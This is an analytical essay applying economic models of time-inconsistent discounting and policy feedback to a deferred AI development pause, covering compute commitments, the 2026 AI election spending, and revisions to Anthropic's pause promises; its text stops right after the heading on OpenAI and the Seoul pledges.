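Harstad (2020), in *Technology and Time Inconsistency*, examined how a government should invest if it expects its successors to be less patient than it would like. It may expect this because of hyperbolic discounting or because it fears losing power. In his model, a government cannot commit its successors to anything, but it can leave them wind farms or oil rigs, which change what they will want to do.

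His measure of this motive, s*, compares two effects of an investment on future utility, both discounted from today. The direct effect holds later decisions fixed. The total effect also includes how the investment changes those decisions.

s* = (total effect ÷ direct effect) − 1

Suppose each unit of pollution a later government cuts will avoid 12 units of harm the year after. With β at 0.75 and no other discounting, that government counts the harm as 9, so it keeps cutting until cutting another unit would cost it 9. Now suppose today's government leaves it one more unit of clean power.

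- **Direct effect.** The later government could cut pollution by the same amount as before and save 9. Today's government, for which the saving is in the future, counts it as 0.75 × 9 = 6.75.
- **Total effect.** In the simplest case, the later government spends the same amount as before and cuts one more unit of pollution. This avoids 12 units of harm, which today's government counts as 9.

So s* is 9 ÷ 6.75 − 1, or one third. Today's government should value clean power a third more highly than an investor who receives its full direct return does, and it can get investors to build the right amount by subsidising clean power.

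Under exponential discounting β is 1, and the later government keeps cutting until the next unit costs it 12. Saving 12 and avoiding 12 units of harm are worth the same, so s* is zero. The later government is already doing what today's government would want, so by the envelope theorem a small push in either direction gains nothing.

The sign of s* depends on how an investment affects later decisions. The working paper *Investment Policy for Time-Inconsistent Discounters* (Harstad, 2015) distinguishes three types of capital. Green capital, such as renewable energy, makes it cheaper to cut pollution, so the government should subsidise it. Brown capital, such as drilling equipment, makes it more expensive to cut pollution, so the government should tax it. The government should also tax adaptation capital, such as crops that tolerate a hotter climate, because people who can live with pollution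 have less reason to reduce it, a result Harstad admits may seem provocative. These results don't rely on the usual argument that polluters harm others without paying for it. In the published paper, Harstad finds that time inconsistency can justify subsidies about as large as that argument does, and that the two together justify a larger subsidy than the sum of what each justifies alone.

A government that follows this advice can appear to be stalling. Harstad begins the working paper with a 2008 speech in which President George W. Bush rejected "sudden and drastic emissions cuts" in favour of investment in new technology. A sophisticated government might say this, but so might one that only wanted to delay the cuts. One way to tell them apart is to check whether the government also taxes brown capital, which a procrastinator would not want to do.

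### Why basic research may deserve more

Wind turbines make it cheaper to cut pollution, better designs make turbines cheaper to build, and basic research makes designs cheaper to improve. The table shows how much more an investment is worth to today's government than its direct effect, using Harstad's formulas for the case in which each stage adds one for one to the next.

| Stage | Quasi-hyperbolic discounting, β = 0.75 | Hyperbolic discounting, α = 1 |
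|---|---|---|
| Cutting pollution | 0% | 0% |
| Building turbines | 33% | 33% |
| Designing better turbines | 33% | 50% |
| Basic research | 33% | 60% |

Under hyperbolic discounting, the discount rate keeps falling with distance into the future, so today's government disagrees with each of its successors about what the later ones should do. Research influences all these successors, and its extra value grows with the number of decisions that depend on it. Under quasi-hyperbolic discounting, today's government and the next one disagree only about what the next one should do, so there is only one decision to correct.

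The case for favouring basic research is therefore weaker than the case for subsidising green capital at all, since nobody knows which discounting formula describes governments better. Under quasi-hyperbolic discounting, today's government expects its successor to invest too little in general, so it would subsidise research that helps the successor build more capital, even brown capital. By the same reasoning, a government could fund research on AI chips and make a later pause less attractive to its successor.

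### Climate policy when nobody can bind a successor

Karp (2004), in *Global Warming and Hyperbolic Discounting*, studies the same difficulty for a pollutant that builds up over time. In his model, a series of regulators each choose emissions for one period and influence their successors only through the pollution they leave behind. If the damage from accumulated pollution does not affect the benefit of emitting more, a regulator who could set emissions for every period would start with higher emissions than these regulators but end with less pollution.

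Postponing effort is therefore not a mistake in itself. A deferred pause resembles the plan of a regulator who can bind successors, with more growth now and more restraint later. It becomes a problem when a government without that power allows the growth now but the later restraint does not follow.

Karp also found that if successors cut emissions more when they inherit more pollution, today's regulator has a reason to allow more pollution and leave the cuts to them. The equivalent in AI would be a government that let capabilities advance so that its successor would be alarmed enough to pause development.

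Some policies bind successors because their effects last. In *Carbon prices for the next thousand years* (Gerlagh and Liski, 2013), each generation cares about its distant descendants but cannot trust the next generation to pass on any savings. Cutting emissions helps those descendants more reliably, because the effect on temperature peaks 60 to 70 years later, and the generations in between have no reason to undo the benefit, since they care about the distant future too.

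With a constant discount rate of 2 per cent a year, Gerlagh and Liski's model gives a carbon price of €8.40 per tonne. With rates of 2.6 per cent in the short term and 0.1 per cent in the long term, the price rises to €116.40, although people save the same share of their income. Most of this rise comes from the very low long-term rate, since a constant rate of 0.1 per cent gives an even higher price of €151.80. But that constant rate also implies that people save 30 per cent of output instead of a more realistic 25. The published version, *Consistent climate policies* (Gerlagh and Liski, 2018), estimates that the value of binding successors raises the emissions tax by a factor of 20.

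A pause in AI development lacks this advantage. A company that doesn't start a training run this year can start it next year, probably on better chips. Only the work people do during the pause lasts, such as research they complete or monitoring equipment they install.

Other models suggest that being able to bind successors is worth less than these figures imply. Iverson and Karp (2021), in *Carbon Taxes and Climate Commitment with Non-constant Time Preference*, find that fixing climate policy for 100 years adds less than 2 per cent to its value, though fixing it permanently would be very valuable. In the 2017 version, they explain that when discount rates fall gradually, a government barely disagrees with its near successors but disagrees more with later ones. Li, Wong and Zhao (2026) find that present bias hardly changes the best level of carbon taxes and investment subsidies, but does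 change how much people gain from them.

These results are weak evidence against binding a government to a pause three years ahead. Iverson and Karp's planners disagree about the welfare of distant generations, whereas an election or a sudden aversion to immediate losses can make a government disagree with the next one.

Climate models also help show whether one pause makes another more likely. Iverson and Karp find that if each extra tonne of carbon does more damage than the last, strong policy today gives later governments less reason to act. Planners who foresee this set a carbon tax 45 per cent lower than they otherwise would. A successful first AI pause might likewise reduce the danger enough to weaken the case for a second.

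The opposite happens in *Time perspective and climate change policy* (Karp and Tsur, 2008). In its model, each government either stabilises greenhouse gases or carries on as usual, and the yearly risk of a catastrophe rises with their concentration and never falls. Stabilising is worth much more if later governments will do it too, because otherwise it only delays the rise in risk. When the cost of stabilising is moderate, governments may always stabilise or never do so, depending on what they expect of one another. If discount rates are lower for the more distant future, governments may also carry on for a while and stabilise later.

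Which model fits AI depends on what a pause achieves. If researchers use the pause to make AI permanently safer, a second pause becomes less necessary. If the pause only keeps the danger from growing, it is worth little unless later governments also limit the danger.

### Stranded assets

A stranded asset loses its value before the end of its working life, as a coal plant does when a carbon tax makes it unprofitable. In the pause model, capital protects its owners because it makes a pause more expensive, but it can also expose them to a later tax rise. Before a power station is built, a government has reason to promise a low tax to encourage investment. Once the station exists, its owner cannot move it elsewhere, so a higher tax no longer prevents that investment.

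Kalkuhl, Steckel and Edenhofer (2020), in *All or nothing*, study a government that strands assets by departing from the carbon tax it announced. If investors foresee this, the government's choice can match their expectations in only two outcomes, either no carbon tax or a tax so high that nobody invests in fossil fuels. Neither outcome strands any assets. Which one prevails depends on the lobbying power of the owners of land and fossil resources.

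An AI pause could also have two outcomes, as in the earlier example of companies that prepare only if they expect a halt. Companies might keep K at 6 if they expect the pause and raise it to 10 if they do not. But the temptation to exploit investors is probably weaker than with a carbon tax, because a pause raises no revenue. A government that wanted to exploit finished data centres would be more likely to tax them and keep them running.

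A government may also encourage the wrong investment while trying to do good. In *The Gas Trap* (Harstad and Holtsmark, 2024), a climate coalition that produces natural gas is tempted to sell more of it to displace coal. Investors who expect this put less money into renewables, and emissions may end up higher. Harstad and Holtsmark discuss, as one remedy, a tax on exploring for gas, which would apply before companies had sunk money into producing it. A government that helps its most careful AI company stay ahead of reckless ones could fall into a similar trap. Its help might reduce the danger this year, but investors would put more money into frontier models and less into alternatives.

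### Which AI investments make a pause dearer

Harstad developed his categories for pollution, so applying them to AI takes some judgement. The table sorts some likely investments using the pause model.

| Investment | What it changes | Effect on a later pause |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres built for frontier training | Raises K | Dearer |
| Businesses that rely on frequent new models | Raises k | Dearer |
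| Chip monitoring and other verification tools | Lowers k and c₀, because inspectors can stop training without closing whole sites | Cheaper |
| Research that identifies which models are dangerous | Lowers K, because the pause can cover fewer activities | Cheaper |
| Research that makes new models safe | Lowers D | Less necessary |
| Defences against attacks that use AI | Lowers D | Less necessary |

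The first two are brown and the next two are green. The last two resemble adaptation, and Harstad's advice would be hard to follow for them. A present-biased government might invest less in defences against cyberattacks to make its successor more willing to pause. But if the successor refused anyway, the country would face the attacks with weaker defences. It also would not make sense to discourage research that makes new models safe, since a pause is only one way to reduce the danger.

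Green investment in AI would have to begin well before a pause. If inspectors need chips that record how companies use them, somebody has to design the chips, manufacturers have to make them, and data centres have to install them. The government that pays for the design may leave office before the chips are useful. That government should value the design work at 50 per cent more than its direct effect, according to the hyperbolic discounting figures in the first table.

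### What Anthropic owes for computing

Anthropic's filing of 10 November 2026 for its planned public share sale lists $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September 2026, and the company expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. If the $451.6 billion includes the $70.7 billion, the bills average about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. A halt in December 2029 would begin partway through that period.

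Anthropic must pay part of this money however little of the computing capacity it uses. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, reports that Anthropic must pay Microsoft at least $44.9 billion, Amazon at least $110 billion and Google at least $121.3 billion. Anthropic's customers, by contrast, can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

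Fixed contracts can turn a loss of income from pausing into a bankruptcy. Suppose a company owes 100 for computing and will earn 130 if it continues or 90 if it pauses. Pausing loses it 40 with or without the debt, so the debt is not itself a cost of pausing. But the debt would leave the paused company 10 short instead of 90 ahead. If the company would go bankrupt, a government would also have to consider the laid-off staff, the customers left without a service and the unpaid suppliers.

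Those suppliers include three of the world's largest companies. Sean describes the commitments as a firm floor under the cloud companies' backlogs of unfilled orders. If the companies rely on those orders to build data centres and borrow money, a pause that bankrupted Anthropic would also hurt them and their lenders. The Berlin School of Economics, summarising a survey of research on fossil fuels, warns that the threatened assets are so valuable that stranding them could endanger financial stability. Anthropic's filing does not show that an AI pause would do the same, because the payments are spread over almost two decades.

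Much of the capacity may not exist yet, either. Sean notes that the cloud companies are paid only as they hand over capacity. If a pause began before they had built it, they and their customers might both avoid some of the expense, depending on the contracts. This is another reason an early pause would be cheaper.

Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Anthropic's October filing also included plans to set up its own data centres. If it owned these data centres, it could no longer count on a landlord to find another tenant for them during a pause.

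### Whether computing capacity keeps its value in a pause

A pause in training would not make all these computers useless, because companies can use many of the same chips to run existing models for customers. In the pause model with K at 10, the government refuses to pause because pausing costs 14. If running existing models recovered just over a fifth of the 10 units that depend on the capital, the cost would fall below 12 and the government would pause. With β at 0.75, it would have to recover just over half.

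There are good reasons to expect some recovery. If every company pauses, nobody can release a better model, so existing models go out of date more slowly and customers have less reason to leave. Companies could use the spare chips to run models faster or sell access more cheaply. People may also take years to find all the profitable uses of existing models.

A company that signs contracts until 2045 is counting on demand to grow, and probably expects much of that growth to come from better models. If all the companies paused training and moved their training chips to serving at once, the price of serving would fall and some chips might sit idle. If only one company paused, its customers could immediately move to a rival with newer models. Income from existing models might therefore cover most of the losses from a pause of a few months, but much less of the losses from a pause of several years.

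The reply also depends on existing models being safe enough to keep selling. If a government paused training because a model already in use had proved dangerous, it would probably have to restrict that model as well. Companies would then lose income from it when they needed that income most.

A company that can easily switch its chips from training models to serving them can also easily switch them back. During a pause, it could keep adding chips to serve its customers, then use them all for a larger training run when the pause ended, or secretly before then. The more value the chips keep during a pause, the more the government depends on being able to tell serving from training. If nobody has built the tools to do that before the pause starts, inspectors may have to shut down whole data centres, and companies would lose their income from serving as well.

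## How a policy gains or loses supporters after it is adopted

Data centre owners and their lenders, suppliers and staff can all lobby against a pause. Whether a promised pause survives until its start date depends partly on whether these opponents grow faster than its supporters, and the promise itself can affect how fast each group grows. Political scientists call this policy feedback, meaning the effect of an existing policy on later politics through the interests, beliefs and organisations it creates.

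### How policies create supporters and opponents

Pierson (1993), in *When Effect Becomes Cause*, described two main ways an adopted policy affects later politics. It gives people resources and incentives to act politically, and it gives them information that shapes how they see their situation. A state pension does both by giving retired people an income to defend and leading workers to plan their savings around it. Campbell (2012) reviewed research on social policy in the United States and Europe and found that existing policies change the public's capacities, interests and beliefs.

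Eric Patashnik's 2008 book *Reforms at Risk* examines why some reforms last after Congress passes them. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many special tax breaks, but the industries that wanted them remained, and Congress gradually added new ones. Airline deregulation in 1978 lasted much better. New airlines entered the market, existing ones rebuilt their routes around hubs, and soon few could easily have gone back to the old system. A law that promises an AI pause is more like the tax reform, unless companies reorganise their business around it.

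Feedback can also undermine a policy. A fuel tax gives drivers a reason to resent it every time they fill up, while the people it protects from pollution may never notice the benefit. A successful policy can lose support if the danger recedes so far that the policy looks unnecessary.

In *Winning coalitions for climate policy* (2015), Jonas Meckling and colleagues argued that governments should support clean industries first and put a price on carbon later, when those industries are strong enough to lobby for it. In *Sequencing to ratchet up climate policy stringency* (2018), Michael Pahle and colleagues argued more generally that each measure should weaken an obstacle to the next. German solar subsidies, for example, helped make panels cheaper, which made stricter limits on emissions less costly.

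### The Inflation Reduction Act

The largest test of this advice so far is the Inflation Reduction Act, the climate law that President Biden signed in 2022. It offered clean-energy tax credits worth up to $730 billion over ten years, according to an estimate cited in *Who will oppose a repeal of the Inflation Reduction Act* (Mihan and Fankhauser, 2025). It imposed few direct losses on anyone. CSIS's *Can Local Economic Interests Affect Congressional Votes on Climate?* reports that 85 per cent of the expected investment and 68 per cent of the jobs are in Republican districts, and describes this as intentional. The law's supporters hoped that Republicans would not want to take the money away from their own voters.

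For a while this seemed to work. In August 2024, 18 House Republicans asked their Speaker to keep the credits, according to Brookings' *What will happen to the Inflation Reduction Act under a Republican trifecta*. Mihan and Fankhauser named 32 who might oppose a full repeal. A consultant quoted in Semafor's *Congress is about to put Biden's climate strategy to the test* expected most of the credits to survive because Republican districts benefited from them.

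In July 2025, Congress passed a budget law that cut them. Breakthrough Journal's *After the Green Vortex* reports that all 14 signatories of the letter who were still in Congress voted for the cuts. The final House vote was 218 to 214, so any two of them could have defeated the bill by switching sides. According to Axios' *Clean energy's political test looms now that Trump bill is law* (2025), 13 House Republicans voted for the House version while urging the Senate to soften it.

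The law did not treat all the credits alike.

| Credit | What the 2025 law did |
|---|---|
| Electric cars | Ended it in September 2025 |
| Home solar panels and insulation | Ended it in December 2025 |
| New wind and solar farms | Ended it for projects that neither start construction by July 2026 nor operate by the end of 2027 |
| Clean-energy factories | Mostly kept it, but ended it early for wind parts |
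| Nuclear, geothermal and battery storage | Kept it into the 2030s, with new limits on foreign suppliers |
| Carbon capture | Kept it |

The amount of investment does not explain this pattern, because companies were building far more wind and solar power than nuclear or geothermal. Party politics probably explains more of it. President Trump had campaigned against wind power and electric cars, while nuclear power and carbon capture had Republican supporters before 2022. Lobbying had some effect. Social Europe's *When Ideology Trumps Economic Interests* reports that green lobbies helped delay the end of the wind and solar credits until mid-2026.

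### Why investment gave so little protection

Companies had announced $843 billion of clean-energy investment since 2022 but had spent only $321 billion, according to a *New York Times* report summarised in EHN's *Republicans push to repeal clean energy tax breaks*. The unfinished projects had fewer workers and owners to defend them. Owners of projects already operating had less reason to oppose the new law, because it let existing wind farms keep their tax credits.

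For the Kleinman Center's *Breaking Down or Charging Up?*, Parrish Bergquist and Michael Shepherd interviewed people near two Ford battery plants and found the same attitude. Local leaders wanted public money for their own plant but cared little about the wider policy. When asked about a possible repeal, they said their money was already in place. Many also thought Ford had spent too much to pull back. But in December 2025, Ford announced that it would shift both plants away from electric vehicles and lay off many of the workers at the Kentucky plant.

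Opponents of the Michigan plant were better organised than the people it would benefit. Most of its future workers did not yet live nearby, while the residents who disliked it did. In August 2024, three challengers won seats on the township board after campaigning against the plant. Bergquist and Shepherd also compared counties that received clean-energy factories with similar counties that did not, and found no sign that the factories had won Kamala Harris any votes.

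Voters may not have known which politicians to credit for clean-energy projects. DeSmith, in *For policymakers, standing behind the curtain comes with risks*, describes surveys of more than 5,000 people by Gazmararian, Jensen and Tingley (2026). Forty-nine per cent gave their governor at least some credit for the projects, and 41 per cent gave some to Biden. People who lived near a project were more likely to know about it but no more likely to credit Biden. Business leaders and governors had mostly praised state and local officials.

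However, there is some evidence that a policy can gain supporters in places that benefit from it. The 2022 law offered larger credits in certain areas that depended on fossil fuels. *Green Subsidies and Local Transitions* (Balkir, 2026) compared these areas with similar ones that did not qualify. Support for state renewable-energy requirements rose by 5 percentage points more in the areas with larger credits, and by 10.5 points among moderate Republicans. Construction wages also rose by 7 per cent relative to the comparison areas, which may be part of the reason.

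These findings are compatible because voters can grow fonder of renewable energy without punishing a representative who votes to cut its subsidies, particularly if they agree with that representative on most other issues. The investment seems to have won over some of the public and delayed the cuts somewhat, but it did not save the credits the governing party most disliked.

Clean energy is only a partial guide to AI. The clean-energy strategy relied on voters noticing a benefit, crediting the right politicians and voting accordingly. An AI pause would hit a few very large companies, which could lobby whether or not voters noticed anything. Clean-energy companies also lobbied directly, but party loyalty mostly outweighed their efforts. AI had no such clear party divide in 2026, so direct lobbying may have more influence on it.

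### Who would fight over a pause

Investors and the companies that supply chips and computing have the most obvious reason to oppose a pause. They also react before one starts. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) reports that technology shares fell after the November midterms on fears of slower data-centre construction.

More than a billion people use AI, but they may be weaker opponents of a pause in training than one would expect from their number, because they would keep the products they already have. They would lose improvements they have not yet seen, much as the future workers in Michigan stood to lose jobs they did not yet have. A government that also restricted existing models would face a much angrier public.

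In 2026, local politics mostly went against data centres, even though regions that have them might be expected to defend them. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. As with the battery plant, the neighbours were already there to object, and a finished data centre needs few permanent staff.

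Residents who campaign against nearby data centres could help a later pause even if they have no interest in frontier training. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoria could affect about 45 per cent of planned growth in American data-centre capacity. Less construction would make a pause less expensive because companies would have less capital installed. But companies could build abroad instead, and many residents would probably stop campaigning if they won cheaper electricity or a better site.

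The other supporters of restraint include independent evaluators, government testing institutes and safety staff inside AI companies. They know a lot about the subject but are few, and a pause would serve only some of their interests. Mandatory testing gives evaluators steady work while companies keep producing new models, but a long pause would leave them with fewer models to test. Safety staff would gain time for research, but many depend on their employer for pay and shares. Both groups may find pacing easier to support than a pause.

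AI companies now appear on both sides. On 12 September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI business all endorsed a slower pace (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Berkowitz suggests that this may have been their only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their endorsement would look like a bid for "regulatory capture". The suspicion is reasonable, because a market leader can profit from rules that hold back its rivals.

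### Campaign money in 2026

OpenAI shows how divided the industry is. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed pacing, but its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC that campaigns for light regulation. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The strategy of Leading the Future and allied groups was to build up a huge fund, reward allies in both parties and make an example of opponents. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) traces this strategy to Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC.

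*Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (Axios, July 2026) described AI safety groups as far behind the industry in fundraising, but they spent more on the elections. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that groups that favour stronger rules spent $44.4 million and industry groups spent $27.9 million, for a total of $72.3 million. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) uses a different tracker and reports $79 million across 68 seats. The $250 million reported in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) also includes spending by cryptocurrency groups.

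| Groups | Main backers | What they want | General-election record, according to Gage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), the Brockmans | Light regulation and one federal law that overrides state laws | Lost three competitive races; won mostly in safe seats |
| Public First | Anthropic, Dario Amodei and Anthropic researchers | Binding rules for frontier companies | Its Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost |
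| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | To make AI-industry money a liability for candidates | All 11 of their targets lost |

Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm, though Sledge reports that it barred the use of its donations on elections.

The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. The industry's money may have helped defeat Bores without changing the position the district's representative would take on AI safety.

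Industry groups then became much more cautious. By late October, only 5 per cent of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge. The most the industry spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline".

These records are weak evidence of what AI money achieved. The 11 defeated targets include the Ohio senator Jon Husted twice, because both groups opposed him, and most were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Public First's mixed results also suggest that a candidate's party mattered more than AI money. Win rates can also mislead when a group backs favourites. Fairshake boasted of a 92 per cent success rate, but White found that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate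 was the favourite and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

The election results may affect lawmakers' behaviour. A super PAC can influence legislators who never receive or lose any money, as long as they fear it could defeat them. Hashim expects members of Congress to be less afraid of industry money now, and thinks strong AI legislation is much more likely. But Irwin and colleagues expect the Democratic majority to divide over AI, because the Democrats who won are so varied.

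The industry could also spend far more next time. The two sides spent $72.3 million in total, which is less than Anthropic expects to spend on computing every six hours, on average, in the years around a 2029 halt.

### What a deferred pause creates before it starts

A law passed in 2026 that ordered a halt in December 2029 would create opponents immediately. Companies would know what they stood to lose, investors would mark down the companies' shares, and both would have three years to seek a repeal. The people the halt would protect would have gained nothing yet.

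The size of each person's stake makes this worse, as the economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 about interest groups in general. In the earlier example, the halt causes a loss of 100 units and brings 120 units of safety. If five companies share the loss, each loses 20 units and has good reason to hire lobbyists. If 100 million people share the benefit, each gains about a millionth of a unit, and hardly any of them will write to their representative about it.

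Meckling and Pahle recommend sequencing a policy so that its losses come later, and using the delay to build support. A deferred pause also postpones losses, but if it only sets a start date, it gives opponents time to organise without building support for the pause. The American rise in the pension age may have survived its long delay partly because the future pensioners who would lose from it were no better organised than the people who would benefit.

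A government could instead use the three years to give some people a stake in the halt. If it required testing from the first year, evaluators would gain income, staff and a reason to defend the rules. If it bought chips that record how companies use them, their manufacturers would want the inspections to go ahead. It could also reward companies that prepare for the halt. A company that had spent money preparing would resent a late reprieve for rivals that had not, and might lobby to keep the date.

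Early measures would also give the government a record of keeping its word, as pacing does. But if it waived the first test, companies would learn that the halt was probably negotiable too.

The clean-energy case suggests that these new supporters alone would not be enough. An evaluator with a secure testing contract might defend testing but not the halt, much as local leaders defended their own battery plant. The government would do better to make some of these supporters' income depend on the halt, for example by signing contracts for inspections that begin when the halt starts.

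The 2025 budget law was easier to pass partly because it spared wind farms that were already running. Letting AI companies keep selling their existing models during a pause might similarly weaken their opposition to it.

Once a pause began, it would create new supporters. Inspectors would have jobs, and workers whose employers had been waiting for a better model to replace them might keep their jobs longer. Companies with popular existing models would face no competition from newer ones, and might lobby to extend the pause after the danger had passed.

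These supporters would come too late to help keep the start date. Leading the Future ended the 2026 campaign with just over $20 million and says it is preparing for 2028. The U.S. Congress elected that year would be the last able to repeal a halt due in December 2029 before it takes effect.

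## What AI companies did with their promises to pause

If an AI company regrets a promise to pause, its board can rewrite the promise without going through Congress. But these companies publish dated versions of their safety policies, so outsiders can see which words changed and what else was happening at the time.

Present bias, competition and learning should each change a company's promise in a different way. A present-biased company would loosen its promise as the pause came close, whatever its rivals did. A company worried about competition would loosen it when rivals caught up and tighten it again if they slowed down. A company that was learning could name the discovery that changed its mind, and some discoveries would lead it to adopt stricter rules.

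### Anthropic's promise in 2023

Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that September. The policy sorted AI models into safety levels by how dangerous they could be and listed precautions for each level. Anthropic said it would pause training, delay releases or do both if its ability to build stronger models outran its ability to take the precautions. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming a British government proposal, the company said it was adopting the policy unilaterally and called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable part.

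Anthropic's trigger for pausing was fairly precise. The company would test for dangerous abilities every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as well as more computing power. It aimed to get a warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute short of the level that worried it. If the warning came before the precautions were ready, Anthropic would stop training and work out whether the test had been too cautious. If the danger was real, it would resume training only once the precautions were in place.

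Anthropic wrote and graded these tests itself, so it could have used that review to delay a pause, like the government that keeps ordering more tests. In other ways the promise was well made. The company promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to stop. It also ruled out an obvious excuse in advance by writing that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

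Anthropic did allow one exception based on rivals' behavior. If, for example, a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, the company might loosen its restrictions after consulting governments, and would publish its reasons as far as possible.

The weakest part of the policy was the procedure for changing it. The board could amend the policy after consulting the company's oversight trust, and the only penalty would be damage to the company's reputation.

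### Looser wording as the thresholds came closer

Anthropic revised the policy three times before 2026. The table gives some of the changes and the company's reasons for them.

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Tests at least every six months instead of every three, and no fixed sixfold margin | Frequent testing left too little time to improve the tests, and nobody could yet measure the margin precisely |
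| March 2025 | No more promise to define each level's tests before reaching the level below | Dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels |
| May 2025 | No promise that level-3 security would stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model | Few employees could do it, so they added little risk |

Much of this looks like learning. Anthropic's public log of its policy (Anthropic, 2026) includes a 2024 review in which the company admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and left basic techniques out of others. A company that only wanted to escape its promise would have had little reason to publish that. The October 2024 version of the policy also added a threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI development.

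However, the changes in the table all made the policy easier to comply with. Anthropic made the last one eight days before announcing that it was applying level-3 protections to a new model. A present-biased company would behave like this, but so would one that studied a requirement closely only when it was about to have to meet it. Internal records could help distinguish the two explanations. If the security staff had called the insider requirement unnecessary a year earlier, learning would be the better explanation. It would also help to know whether these last-minute reviews ever found a missing precaution.

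The central promise remained in place after all three revisions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened by describing a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

### The revision of February 2026

On 10 February 2026, two weeks before it replaced the policy, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research. But it added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like.

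Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the industry-wide measures that the company "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one company paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who told TIME that it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". It also quotes a board member who preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast", an allusion to Odysseus, as in Strotz's epigraph.

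An appendix describes when Anthropic will still wait. It concerns "highly capable" models, roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
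| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety case | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
| A competitor adopts a much better precaution that Anthropic could match at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The table leaves out the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless. In that case the appendix doesn't require a delay. Anthropic also decides for itself whether the evidence is clear and whether its lead is significant.

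Anthropic attributes the change to competition, and the new text is consistent with that. But companies were already competing in 2023, and Anthropic had thought about rivals carefully enough to write a narrow exception for them. It also wrote in 2026 that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". It was therefore acting on a forecast, which is weaker new information than a discovery.

Some of the revision is easier to explain as learning. Anthropic had found that it could not specify in advance which precautions future models would need, so it now asks for a convincing argument instead of a fixed list of precautions. That difficulty would justify a vaguer standard, but it doesn't explain why the standard should depend on what rivals do.

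Anthropic may also have already achieved part of what it wanted from its 2023 promise. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says that company frameworks of this kind served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. If Anthropic made the promise partly to persuade others to follow, it had less to gain from keeping the promise once they did, as in Kydland and Prescott's theory. The company says it still wants to lead by example, so this can only be part of the explanation.

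Present bias is hard to rule out because the company loosened its promise just when the threshold was getting close. One possible test is to change the earlier example, in which a pause loses 10 units and avoids 14 units of harm a year later, so that the pause avoids only 4 units if rivals carry on.

- A company without present bias refuses to pause alone, because 3.8 (4 after ordinary discounting) is less than 10. If its rivals pause too, it goes ahead, because 13.3 is more than 10.
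- A company with a β of 0.6 refuses in both cases. Even if every rival pauses, it counts the benefit as only 7.98.

The two companies behave identically as long as rivals keep training. Outsiders could tell them apart only if the rivals stopped, or if Anthropic had such a large lead that it could no longer cite rivals as a reason not to pause.

Readers also disagreed about whether Anthropic had broken a promise. In the online discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, some pointed out that early writing about such commitments had mentioned escape clauses and had expected the commitments to work mainly by influencing governments. One reader replied that it would be odd to read "if needed, we will delay" as "unless other groups are not also delaying". Anthropic's 2023 text supports that reader's view, since its escape clause covered only an emergency.

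In April 2026, Anthropic added a sentence clarifying that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Every company has that freedom, so the sentence doesn't commit Anthropic to anything. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) kept the appendix about competitors.

### OpenAI's clause and the Seoul pledges

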